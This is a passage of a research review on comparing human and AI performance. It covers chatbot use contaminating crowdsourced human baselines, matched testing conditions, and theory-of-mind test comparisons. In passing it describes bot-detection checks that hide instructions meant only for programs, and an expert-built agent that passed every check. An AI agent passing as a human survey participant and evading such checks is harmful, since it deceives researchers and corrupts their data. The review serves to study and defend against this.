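Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026) found a much higher rate in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*. They recorded typing in three Prolific studies with 928 participants in mid-2025, looked for people who pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of their answers, and checked each case by hand. About 9% had submitted answers that they apparently hadn't typed, and these people outscored the rest by up to 1.5 standard deviations. The text could have come from a chatbot, but some of them may have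 had human help, because they were more than twice as likely as the others to share a location with another participant.

Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey about drones on two platforms in July and August 2025. They flagged participants who both copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted at least once per open-ended question, or admitted using AI. They flagged 4 of 50 people on Prolific and 41 of 49 on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

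Zhang and colleagues looked for AI agents that complete the whole survey. They chose five checks that almost nobody failed in person, such as detecting unnatural typing and hiding instructions that only a program would read. At least one check was failed by 6% of 200 Prolific respondents and 2.4% of the people tested in person, but the difference is not significant. If every agent and 2.4% of real people fail, about 4% of the Prolific respondents were agents.

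The lowest figures for AI use come from a study that Prolific funded and that used Prolific's own detector. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 providers, but about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Prolific has an interest in a low number, and outside researchers can't test the detector.

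| Study | What it could detect | Prolific | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | ChatGPT use during a study | 1.0% of submissions | Not tested |
| Asher and colleagues | Pasted text, too few keystrokes | About 9% of participants | Not tested |
| Xu and Malkin | Copying and pasting, admitted use | 8% of participants | 83.7% of participants |
| Zhang and colleagues | Agents completing the survey | 6.0% of respondents | 41.0% of respondents |
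| Retraction Watch | Text that a human probably didn't write | Under 1% across 12 providers | About 16% of responses |

Mechanical Turk does badly in every study that includes it, but perhaps not only because of chatbots. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 40.8% of Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so they may not have been independent people. The flagged responses in the Prolific-funded study were also poor, whereas chatbots outperformed people on the same survey. The study's lead author, Andrew Gordon, attributes those responses to old-fashioned scripts that click through surveys. Whatever the cause, a human baseline from Mechanical Turk now needs much stronger proof that humans took part. Amazon announced that it would stop accepting new customers for the service at the end of July 2026.

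The estimates for Prolific conflict less than they seem to. Sehgal and colleagues averaged over more than 127,000 studies of every kind, while a keystroke test works only where people have to write, which is also where a chatbot saves the most effort. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) estimated that about a third of the Prolific workers they asked to summarize medical abstracts in 2023 used AI. Chance could also explain some of the difference, since with 4 of 50 people flagged, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 19%.

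When asked directly in a survey reported by Stanford GSB, a business school, about a third of participants said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. In the survey by Sehgal and colleagues, only 11% said they had ever used AI on a Prolific study of any kind. Some people may not admit it. Others may have forgotten, since the donors had made about 1,750 submissions each on average and many had used ChatGPT on very few of them.

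A low estimate of AI use based on keystrokes would be weak evidence for tests of intent, because most of them are multiple choice, and a person who photographs the question and then clicks on the chatbot's answer doesn't paste anything. Sehgal and colleagues found that 53% of affected submissions involved a choice, a rating or another fixed-format answer, which Prolific's detector for AI-written text doesn't cover. Response times may not settle whether a person or a machine answered, either. Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026), in *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, found several people among 39 Prolific participants whose reaction times looked like simulated data. But the sample is very small, and the resemblance doesn't prove that a machine responded.

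### What discourages it

Veselovsky and colleagues also tested ways to reduce AI use by randomly assigning 720 workers to nine versions of the summarizing task. The table gives the estimated share of workers who used AI under three of those versions, according to three measures.

| Version of the task | Text classifier | Workers' own reports | Time and pasting clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request or obstacle | 27.6% | 15.8% | 10.9% |
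| Direct request not to use AI | 24.0% | 3.0% | 7.1% |
| Direct request, and text shown as an image | 15.9% | 6.6% | 4.0% |

Veselovsky and colleagues' estimates of AI use ranged from 10.9% to 27.6% for the same workers on the same task, depending on the measure. Asking workers directly not to use AI cut admitted use by four-fifths, but the classifier's estimate fell by only about an eighth. Some workers may have kept using AI and stopped admitting it. Summaries from workers who received the request also kept fewer of the abstract's key terms. Showing the abstract as an image made AI harder to use in 2023, but chatbots can now read images.

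Xu and Malkin got mixed results as well. On Prolific, they flagged 4 of 50 participants for using AI, and none of 50 when they asked participants to agree not to use it. That difference is too small to rule out chance. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting, and their estimate of AI use fell from 83.7% to at least 27.5%. But 29.4% of participants then gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. Blocking AI use could therefore make a human baseline too low instead of too high.

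*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text. This is an upper limit on AI use, since people also copy text for other reasons. In the main study, the researchers blocked copying and pasting, and only 4.7% of participants tried it. They still found identical nonsensical answers from people who had passed the other checks.

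Participants have little to lose by using AI. In the study by Sehgal and colleagues, workers were paid for 99.6% of their AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 where the instructions had clearly banned AI and the researchers had made a decision on payment. A few workers accounted for most of the AI use, and without the top 5% of users, the rate of AI use would have been 0.40%. Tracking people across studies might therefore help more than adding checks to each one. Stricter checks can also catch the wrong people. Prolific warns that typing-speed checks, used alone, flag fast typists and people working from notes.

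Checks for AI agents have worked so far partly because evading them is expensive. An expert who knew all the checks used by Zhang and colleagues built an agent that passed every one it attempted, but each survey cost $6.23 to complete and paid only $1. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, are not reassured, because AI is getting cheaper so quickly. They expect platforms to move towards video and biometric checks, which would drive away undocumented workers, political minorities and others with reason to avoid being registered. Platforms could then be more certain that their participants were human, but would have a less diverse pool.

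### What AI use does to a human score

Some AI-assisted answers probably end up in published data. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, and 44 had noticed AI use. Most of the 44 had excluded such answers at least once, but six had kept them without special treatment.

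The effect on a human baseline is a weighted average. If a share *c* of the answers come from AI, people alone are right with probability *h*, and AI-assisted answers are right with probability *m*, then

$$\text{observed score} = (1-c)h + cm$$

Suppose that people are right 75% of the time and AI-assisted answers are right 95% of the time.

| Share of answers from AI | Observed "human" score |
|---|---|
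| 0% | 75.0% |
| 1% | 75.2% |
| 9% | 76.8% |
| 41% | 83.2% |
| 80% | 91.0% |

At 1% AI use, the error is too small to matter. At 9%, it is 1.8 points, which can change the result of a close comparison. A model four points worse than unassisted people would appear 5.8 points worse, which puts it outside a five-point margin. At 80%, a model that scores 85% would appear six points behind people when it is ten points ahead of unassisted people.

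The rates in the studies above can't be used directly as *c*, because they count participants or submissions and *c* is a share of answers. In the data from Sehgal and colleagues, 40% of affected submissions contained only one exchange with ChatGPT. If 9% of participants each used a chatbot's answers for half the items, *c* would be 4.5% and the observed score would be 75.9%.

AI use doesn't always raise the score. Only 67.4% of the participants whom Xu and Malkin flagged answered a reading comprehension question correctly, compared with 90.9% of everyone else, even though all the chatbots the researchers tried got it right. The flagged participants may have used AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly on the rest. Including them lowers the overall score to 85.4%. But 41 of the 46 flagged people were on Mechanical Turk, so some of the difference may come from the platform.

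Researchers who know *c* and *m* can work backwards to the unassisted score:

$$h = \frac{\text{observed score} - cm}{1-c}$$

This correction works well when little of the data comes from AI. With 9% contamination, a two-point error in *m* changes the estimate of *h* by only 0.2 points. With 80% contamination, the same error changes it by eight points, so an observed score of 91% could mean that people are right anywhere from 67% to 83% of the time. When contamination is that high, it is better to collect new data than to correct the existing data.

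Screening for high scorers makes the problem of AI use worse. If 9% of participants use AI throughout and nearly all of them score in the top half, keeping only the top half doubles their share to about 18%. A baseline based on the best individual is even more vulnerable, because that person's answers may have come from a chatbot.

Contamination also usually makes a system look more human-like than it is. Suppose a model gives the same answer as unassisted people 70% of the time and the same answer as AI-assisted participants 95% of the time. If 9% of participants use AI, the model's measured agreement with the human sample is 72.3%, and if 80% do, it is 90%. AI-assisted answers also tend to resemble one another, as Veselovsky and colleagues found with the summaries, so a contaminated sample would understate how much people disagree.

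## Experiments that change the testing conditions

Even if researchers recruit the right people, pay them well and prevent them from using chatbots, the comparison can mislead if people and the AI system take the test under different conditions. People may get instructions and practice while a model gets one line of text, or a model may get three attempts while people get one. Several experiments have changed these conditions, and in some the change reversed the result.

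### Performance and competence

Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that comparisons between people and machines should separate performance on a test from competence, the underlying ability. Behaviour can hide what a person or a machine knows. Babies, for example, stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, so they apparently expect unsupported objects to fall. Yet they drop their toys as though they didn't know this, perhaps because their hands are clumsy.

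Performance can also exceed competence. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, compare a student who passes by cheating with one who knows the material but fails from nerves. They argue that AI researchers look out for models that pass without the ability being tested, but often overlook models that have the ability and fail. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that a model may be unable to answer in the format a test requires, yet show the relevant ability in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers.

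Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons fair, and illustrates each with experiments on image recognition. One is to give machines the same limits as humans. Human eyes blur fine detail before it reaches the brain, while programs receive that detail. Changes too small for people to see can therefore make a program mistake a cat for a dog, which looks like a deep difference in how the two see. When researchers put a model of the retina in front of the programs, only visible changes could fool them, and people who glimpsed the altered cat called it a dog too.

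Another way to change the testing conditions is to give people the same limits as machines. Programs labeled certain meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle", which people wouldn't say unprompted, but the programs had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people also had to choose from such labels, they agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.

The remaining option is to make the task equivalent for people and programs, even if this means giving them different material. People can recognize an airplane from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply once the patch shrinks past a critical size. Researchers used people to find such patches, then tested programs on them. The programs' accuracy declined gradually, so the researchers inferred a fundamental difference between people and programs. When another team used programs to find the patches,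 the programs' accuracy dropped sharply too.

Differences sometimes remain under fair conditions. Early image programs, for example, struggled to judge whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best program was still near chance after a million. Those programs are now old, but a gap that remains under fair conditions is still better evidence of a difference in ability than one measured without checking whether the conditions were fair.

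In the test of Priya's folder request, limiting the machine could mean hiding files from the assistant that her colleagues can't see. Limiting people could mean making them choose from the same list of outcomes as the assistant. Aligning the task could mean showing colleagues the message in their usual inbox, while giving the assistant the text with a note about who sent it.

### Practice on nested sentences

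The best-known reversal concerns grammar. In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red", the verb "holds" has to agree with "man", despite the plural nouns nearby. *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) tested whether four versions of the language model GPT-2 gave the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one. The models were almost perfect on sentences without a phrase like "near the cabinets". They did worse than chance when the sentence included such a phrase and its nouns followed this plural–singular–plural pattern.

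The human results came from an earlier paper by Lakretz's team, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020). Sixty-one psychology students read similar sentences in Italian and reported whether each contained an error. Unlike GPT-2, the students received instructions, 40 practice sentences in each of two sessions, and feedback after every answer.

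In 2023, Andrew Lampinen gave a larger model, Chinchilla, several example sentences before each test sentence, to match the students' preparation. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reports that Chinchilla then beat people even in the hardest conditions. According to Millière and Rathkopf, models given examples also did well on sentences more deeply nested than any the students had seen. Lampinen also reanalysed the students' answers and found that, even after training, they seemed to perform near chance the first few times they met the hardest structures.

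Lampinen changed the model as well as the preparation, so the examples may not account for all of the improvement. Model size alone is unlikely to explain it, since GPT-3, which is also much larger than GPT-2, did no better than chance in the condition where GPT-2 had failed.

Matching the practice corrects one unfair condition but leaves others that favoured the models in the original comparison. The students saw each word for a quarter of a second and couldn't look back. They had to find several kinds of error anywhere in the sentence, whereas GPT-2 only had to rank two forms of one verb.

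The students' slow start also makes it unclear whether practice revealed an ability they already had or taught them a new one. In a test of intent, anyone given feedback on Priya's requests would learn what she tends to want. Researchers can give people and the model the same solved examples and report accuracy on the first few items separately to show how much each learns during the test.

### Extra demands on weaker models

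Developmental psychologists use the term "task demands" for difficulties unrelated to the ability being tested. For instance, a word problem meant to test arithmetic also requires reading. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested 13 open models ranging in size from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They tested each of four abilities with a more demanding and a less demanding method.

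For analogies and trick problems, the more demanding method required the model to write the answer. In one problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting price for the coat is $3, but the correct one is $1.50. In the less demanding version, Hu and Frank checked which of the two answers the model assigned a higher probability. For grammar, they either compared the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect sentence or asked the model in words which was correct. They tested word prediction in a similar way.

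The less demanding method generally produced better results, and its advantage was larger for smaller models. This relationship with size was statistically significant for every ability except the trick problems, though the Pythia family of models showed little sign of it. Hu and Frank also tested one model on analogies and word prediction at ten points in its training, and its ability showed up earlier with the less demanding method.

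A small model could therefore favour the right meaning of a request and still fail to write it down. If researchers compared its written answers with people's clicks, they might wrongly conclude that it had misread the request. However, none of these tasks measured understanding of intent. Today's leading systems are also far more capable than the models tested, so the answer format probably affects their results less. And if the assistant writes the wrong answer and acts on it, its ability to favour the right meaning is of little use to Priya.

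### A framework for matched comparisons

Cowley and colleagues set out a framework with three principles. Researchers should first list what people and the algorithm each bring to the task, such as memory, reading and experience, and keep differences they aren't studying from determining the result. They should also match the trials, ideally by giving people and the algorithm the same items. Finally, they should follow good practice in psychology, including running a pilot, shuffling the items, obtaining ethical approval and asking participants how hard they found the task.

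Their demonstration tests one-shot learning, the ability to learn a category from a single example. In each trial, participants studied five examples of each of five kinds of object, then one example of a new kind, and then sorted six more objects. The objects were computer-generated shapes that nobody had seen before, with letters for names so that language wouldn't help. Blurred reminder images reduced the load on memory. The comparison included 134 workers from Mechanical Turk and an image classifier that compared each object with the examples it had stored.

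| Accuracy | Easy trials | Hard trials |
|---|---|---|
| People, five examples | 94.6% | 71.9% |
| People, one example | 95.8% | 70.4% |
| Classifier, five examples | 92.7% | 79.6% |
| Classifier, one example | 54.4% | 36.7% |

People did about as well with one example as with five, but the classifier's accuracy fell by around 40 points when it had only one. With five examples, the classifier beat people on hard trials, which a single overall score would not have shown.

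The match was imperfect. Participants may have compared the objects directly with the blurred reminders, which takes less learning. Cowley and colleagues also blame the classifier's drop on its poor handling of categories with unequal numbers of examples. If it decides by a vote among several stored images, a category with one image can cast only one vote. The classifier might then detect the resemblance and still give the wrong answer, so its low score may understate how much it can learn from one example. The framework focuses on measuring people fairly, but its designers acknowledge that researchers also need to guard against bias for or against the algorithm.

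### Seven conditions in a test of intent

The same approach applies to requests like Priya's. The table gives a plausible mismatch for each condition and the side it would usually favour.

| Condition | Mismatch | Side favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Shared background | Colleagues know Priya's habits and the assistant doesn't | People |
| Conversation history | The assistant sees earlier messages and people see only the last one | Assistant |
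| Time limits | People have 20 seconds per request and the assistant has no limit | Assistant |
| Reasoning effort | The assistant reasons at length and people answer casually | Usually the assistant, but it depends on the item |
| Tool use | Only the assistant can open and search the folder | Assistant |
| Repeated attempts | The assistant gets three attempts and people get one | Assistant |
| Permission to ask | Only one side can ask Priya a question | The side that can ask |

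Most of these mismatches can also favor the AI. For example, an assistant that has read years of Priya's email may have more background than a crowdworker or even a new colleague.

*Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models* (Tan, Prystawski and colleagues, 2025) varied conversation history for both people and models. The study used transcripts of games in which one player described one of 12 abstract shapes so that others could pick it out. Over six rounds, each group developed its own shorthand. New participants and four open models that can process images then read the messages and tried to identify the shapes.

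Without message history, the models scored only slightly above chance, which was about 8%. People did fairly well from the start, even when the messages came from different games in random order. The models reached about 80% with earlier messages from the same game, but only 30% to 50% with messages from other games. A test without history would therefore have greatly understated how well the models could interpret descriptions with it.

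Even this experiment didn't fully match the conditions for people and models. The models saw the correct answer to every earlier item, while people learned only whether their own answer was right. People and models also had similar average accuracy but found different items difficult. When both read a game in its original order, the correlation between their accuracy on individual items was only 0.10 to 0.27, compared with 0.42 between two halves of the human sample.

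Live contact may matter as well as the words exchanged. In *Don't Say It!* (2026), a study of the word-guessing game Taboo, people guessed 95% of words from spontaneous clues and 85% from clues that describers had time to prepare. Models did better with the prepared clues than with the spontaneous ones. The paper attributes this difference to describers refining spontaneous clues as they go, which helps people in live play but not models that read the clues as fixed text.

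Reasoning effort can change how a model interprets a speaker. Many models now write out reasoning before they answer, and users can often control how much. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changed only this setting. One question was whether someone who says "Some boys play" believes that not all boys play. With more reasoning, 30 of 40 open models interpreted "some", "or", or both more literally. GPT-5 chose the "not all" reading 20.6 percentage points less often at high effort than at minimal effort, though two versions of DeepSeek-V4 chose it more often with more reasoning.

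More reasoning often helped with meanings that depend on context. One model, Qwen3-8B, improved by 17.5 points on a set of indirect answers. But the effect on how it interpreted "some" reversed as its reasoning budget grew. Compared with no reasoning, it chose "not all" 37.2 points more often with 128 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning and 21.8 points less often with 1,024.

Kou and colleagues cite experiments in which people under time pressure also became more literal about "some", though they didn't test people themselves and other researchers dispute the finding. If the finding holds, hurried people and a model that reasons at length could give the same literal answers only because of their test conditions. Researchers have no obvious way to convert a thousand tokens into minutes of human thought, but they can test the model at several reasoning settings and people with and without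 a time limit.

A dispute about letter puzzles shows how tools complicate a comparison. Models did well on analogies in the normal alphabet but worse when researchers scrambled it. One team concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Another replied that the scrambled puzzles require counting positions, which the models did unreliably without a tool for running code. Millière and Rathkopf add that people could look back at the scrambled alphabet as they worked. The file test has the same problem if the assistant has no tool for finding duplicates.

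The best recent evidence on repeated attempts and permission to ask covers only models. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed details from long office and software tasks and counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. Under this rule, a model that is right on 60% of independent attempts would score 94% and appear to beat a colleague who is right 80% of the time on a single attempt. A later success may not help Priya if the first attempt deletes the wrong files.

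Pu and colleagues also tested the models with and without permission to ask for the missing details. The table shows results on one set of tasks for two models that newer ones have since replaced.

| Tasks solved | One detail missing | One missing, may ask | Two details missing | Two missing, may ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 73.7% | 38.7% | 80.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44.7% | 68.4% | 40.3% | 77.4% |

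GPT-5.2 tended to ask too many questions, while Google's Gemini models asked too few. Another language model, which had the missing details, answered the questions, whereas a real requester might be busy or undecided. No people attempted the tasks, so these results can't show whether the models ask as sensibly as people do.

If only one side can ask questions, that could change the comparison a lot. In the earlier calculation, the best guess from Priya's words alone was right 71% of the time. An assistant that could ask her might approach 100%, beating equally perceptive colleagues who couldn't ask by up to 29 points. If both sides can ask, researchers need to report the number of questions as well as accuracy, because asking Priya about every request would produce a high score but save her little time.

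### Abilities and deployed performance

One objection to this matching is that it makes a test less like real use. Ying and colleagues criticize AI benchmarks for relying on simplified tasks that don't reflect real situations. At work, the assistant can see the folder and Priya's colleagues know her, so a test that removes both advantages doesn't show how they would normally handle her request. She wants to know who will handle it better, and if the assistant does better because it can read 3,000 file names in a second, it is still the better choice.

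This objection is right about decisions to deploy a system, but an unmatched test can't explain why one side won. Suppose researchers test colleagues and the assistant both with and without the list of files, and get these scores:

| | Message only | Message and file list |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues | 68% | 84% |
| Assistant | 62% | 82% |

If colleagues normally answer from the message alone and the assistant always sees the list, the assistant leads by 14 points in everyday use. But when both have the same information, it trails by six points without the list and two points with it. The firm could truthfully say that the assistant finds the wanted outcome more often under current working conditions, but not that it understands requests better than the staff do. The firm could remove the assistant's lead by showing everyone the list.

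To compare abilities, researchers should give people and the model the same information and keep practice and effort comparable. A comparison of deployed performance should instead give each what it would have at work. The same model can take both tests if researchers clear its memory in between. People remember the requests, so the two tests need separate groups of people or different requests of similar difficulty.

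People and language models can't be matched perfectly, because people can't set aside what they know about offices and models have read far more text than any person. Just as Cowley and colleagues invented objects, researchers could invent an office with unfamiliar habits and teach those habits to both people and models. This would make the comparison of abilities fairer, but success there would be weaker evidence about requests in Priya's office.

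## Giving people and models the same theory-of-mind tests

Psychologists developed theory-of-mind tests decades before language models existed, so researchers often use these tests to compare people and models. Most test whether someone can work out what another person believes rather than what that person wants. A few cover hints and irony, where the test-taker has to work out what a speaker means.

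### The dispute over false beliefs

In February 2023, Michal Kosinski posted a preprint suggesting that theory of mind might have emerged spontaneously in large language models. The best model, GPT-3.5, seemed to solve false-belief tasks about as well as nine-year-old children. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), the version published in 2024 used 40 tasks written by an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis. GPT-4 solved 75% of them, which Hu and colleagues describe as the level of six-year-olds.

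The children's scores came from earlier studies that used a different kind of test. In one classic version, a child looks at a crayon box, learns that it holds sweets, and predicts what somebody else will think is inside. Kosinski gave GPT-3.5 the story about Sam and the mislabelled popcorn and measured which word the model was likely to write next. After "She believes that the bag is full of", the probability of "chocolate" was 99%. When Sam opened the bag and looked inside, the probability of "popcorn" was 100%. The model's predictions distinguished Sam's belief from the facts, but assigning the model an age equivalent requires children and models to take the same test.

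Within weeks, *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) made small changes to two of Kosinski's stories. One was the story about Sam, and in the other, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, Mark moves the cat to a box, and John comes back. The table gives the probability of GPT-3.5's wrong answer after each change.

| Change to the story | Wrong answer | Probability |
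|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95% |
| Sam can't read | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 98% |
| A friend Sam trusts has told her it holds popcorn | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 94% |
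| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks the cat is where John left it | 99% |

Ullman argued that failures like these should outweigh a good average, just as getting 213 × 261 wrong would count for more than getting 100 small multiplication problems right.

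GPT-3.5 was also sensitive to formatting. With the transparent bag, it favoured "popcorn" when completing a sentence about what Sam loves eating. Ullman had originally reported "chocolate" for this sentence, and traced the difference to an accidental double space in the story. Such sensitivity makes the model's answers unreliable, along with any conclusion drawn from one wording of one story.

Ullman also assumed that people would find the altered stories easy, because even young children understand the principles involved, such as that people can see into an open container. But a reader may understand a principle and still not apply it when the story's wording suggests a different answer. The altered cat stories still state that John "doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away". Someone reading quickly could easily conclude from this that John is wrong about the cat, even if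 the box is made of clear plastic.

Strachan and colleagues gave altered stories of this kind to 757 people, each of whom answered one item. The GPT models did badly, as before, but people also failed on half of the alterations. Since people do have a theory of mind, failing an altered item doesn't prove that a test-taker lacks one.

This doesn't establish that Kosinski was right. Models may still do much worse than people on particular items, and those items remain good evidence of a difference. A model's failure is stronger evidence on an item that 95% of people pass than on one that 55% pass, since 45% of people fail the second item too.

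It is also unclear what the failures have in common. People and models may both have followed a familiar script or overlooked what transparency implies. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-bag story in small steps to find out where models went wrong. The models often didn't infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognizes its contents. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes later work in which stating such implications outright removed many of the errors. That suggests a gap in common sense about seeing rather than an inability to attribute beliefs. This gap would still matter in use, since an assistant that doesn't realize Priya can see her own folder will misjudge what she already knows.

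In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) made a similar complaint about the published study. They acknowledged the study's control trials but asked for tests of further simple explanations, such as learned associations, which researchers who study animal minds have long had to rule out.

### Five tests, 250 people and three models

The study by Strachan and colleagues is the most careful of the early comparisons. It tested 1,907 people across three experiments. The main tests had 250 participants, about 50 per test, while 900 people took a follow-up on faux pas and 757 took the altered false-belief items. The researchers used Prolific to recruit native English speakers aged 18 to 70 with no history of psychiatric conditions or dyslexia, and paid them £12 an hour. They excluded 13 people who seemed to have used a language model or hadn't answered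 the questions.

GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B each took every test 15 times, always in a new chat. The hinting test comes closest to measuring intent inference. It has 16 short stories that end in a remark, and a correct answer has to give both what the remark means and what the speaker wants done. The irony test has 12 stories. In the 12 "strange stories", the test-taker explains why a character said or did something that wasn't literally true, such as a lie or a bluff. The faux pas test has 15 stories like the one about Lisa and the curtains.

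| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Near perfect, like people | Near perfect, like people | Near perfect, like people |
| Hinting | Above people | No significant difference | Below people |
| Irony | Above people | Below people | Below people |
| Strange stories | Above people | No significant difference | Below people |
| Faux pas | Below people | Below people | Above people |

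GPT-4 clearly outscored people on the strange stories (p = 0.00001), but its lead on hints and irony was barely significant (p = 0.040 for each). The comparisons used 15 sessions of one model and about 50 people on a fixed set of stories, so the hinting result applies only to these 16 hints.

Some of the lead may also come from how people write. People typed their answers, and five experimenters marked them. On the new false-belief stories, 5 of 51 people made an error, typically because they didn't name either hiding place. One wrote, "He'll look in the room". That person may have understood the story but not bothered to be specific. Short answers are also risky on the hinting test, where an answer has two parts to get right. The original test allowed a follow-up question when an answer was incomplete, but Strachan and colleagues dropped it for everyone. The change applied equally to people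 and models, but it probably lowers people's scores more than those of a chatbot that writes full paragraphs.

Most of the stories were already public, so they could have been in the models' training data. The researchers therefore wrote new stories with the same logic but different details for every test except irony, whose stories did not come from a public test. People found the new hinting and faux pas stories slightly easier than the old ones. GPT-4 did about as well on the new stories as on the old, which is good evidence against word-for-word memorization, but a model could still have learned a formula that works on every story of a given type. Strachan and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in the false-belief and faux pas tests, whose stories share a rigid structure.

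### What the faux pas test rewarded

On the faux pas test, GPT-4 scored below people and LLaMA2-70B scored above them, which seemed to be the reverse of what one would expect. The score depended only on whether the test-taker answered that the speaker didn't know the fact that made the remark offensive.

GPT-4 hardly ever answered that the speaker knew. Nearly all the GPT models' errors were replies that the story didn't give enough information to be sure. GPT-4 might have been unable to infer what the speaker knew, thought of several explanations without ranking them, or identified the most likely one but declined to commit to it. To find out which, the researchers asked instead whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know. GPT-4 then answered every item correctly, which fits the last possibility. No human group took this version, so the score shows how much the wording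 mattered to GPT-4 but not how GPT-4 compared with people.

Another problem was that "didn't know" was still the right answer every time, so a program that always gave it would also have scored perfectly. To separate inference from habit, the researchers wrote six new stories with three endings each. In one, Michael, who was awkward at school and wrote poetry, meets his old classmate Amanda at a reunion. Amanda tells him she hopes the awkward boy who wrote poetry isn't coming, asks where the bar is, or asks whether he still writes poetry. The first remark suggests that she hasn't recognized him, the last suggests that she has, and the question about the bar gives no clue.

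People and GPT-4 both changed their answers to fit the remark. LLaMA2-70B answered "didn't know" more often after the insult than after the question about the bar, but its answers didn't differ significantly between the bar and the poetry. For every story, it also answered that somebody had said something they shouldn't have, even when Amanda only wanted a drink. Its apparent superiority on the original test probably came from a bias towards answering that people didn't know.

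GPT-4's answers still differed from people's in how often it declined to choose.

| Answered "can't tell" | Speaker seems not to know | No clue | Speaker seems to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4% | 9% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 47% | 19% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the story where Amanda asks where the bar is, "can't tell" seems the most sensible answer, but 91% of people chose a side. The original faux pas test gives credit for choosing, so GPT-4's more cautious answers were scored as a failure to understand.

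When every item has the same correct answer, a test can't distinguish understanding from a tendency to give that answer. The file test would have the same flaw if everyone who wrote "clean up this folder" wanted duplicates deleted, because an assistant that always deleted duplicates would appear to judge intent very well. Researchers need items where the same words have different correct answers, and they should count "can't tell" answers separately from wrong ones.

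Fixed answers can hurt people's scores too. Another question in the test is whether somebody said something they shouldn't have, and the correct answer is always yes. Several people answered no because the speaker had forgotten, which is a moral judgment rather than a misreading. In the follow-up, only 84% of people answered yes even for the stories written as faux pas, while all three models always did. Under the traditional scoring rule, which requires every answer to be right, these people would have been marked as failing to understand. Strachan and colleagues avoided this by scoring only the question about what the speaker knew.

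### Beliefs about beliefs

Harder tests nest one mental state inside another. "I think you believe that she knows" involves three, so psychologists call it third-order. In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2024) tested five models on statements from second to sixth order. They wrote seven new stories of about 200 words, each with ten true-or-false statements about mental states and ten about facts. They didn't publish the stories, to keep them out of future training data.

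Street and colleagues collected an unusually large human sample of 29,259 responses from people in the UK whose first language was English. They set quotas for age and gender and paid $5 for a five-minute survey. Each person read one story twice and judged one statement, so nobody could learn from earlier items. The survey had no attention check, though the survey company removed gibberish and machine-generated responses.

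The scoring matters more than the sample size. For each statement, the researchers scored the majority's answer as the human answer. They did this separately for four versions of the task, which differed in whether the story stayed on screen and whether the question put "true" or "false" first, so each human answer is the majority vote of about 50 people.

| Order | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM | People's majority vote |
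|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| 3 | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| 4 | 73% | 79% | 82% |
| 5 | 82% | 77% | 98% |
| 6 | 93% | 71% | 82% |
| All | 89% | 84% | 90% |

"Adult human performance" in the title refers to the accuracy of a panel's vote. If 51 people each had a 60% chance of judging any statement correctly, and made their mistakes independently, their majority vote would be right about 93% of the time. A vote that scores 90% could therefore come from people who individually score far lower than GPT-4. The researchers had the data to calculate the average individual's score, which would have shown whether this happened.

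The abstract also reports that GPT-4 exceeds adults at sixth order, and the journal version of January 2026 repeats this. But the preprint's own test showed no significant difference there. GPT-4 and people differed significantly only at fifth order, where people did better. Each order has only 14 statements, each in four versions, so one statement that most people misread in every version lowers their score by about seven points. GPT-4's 11-point lead at sixth order amounts to about one and a half statements.

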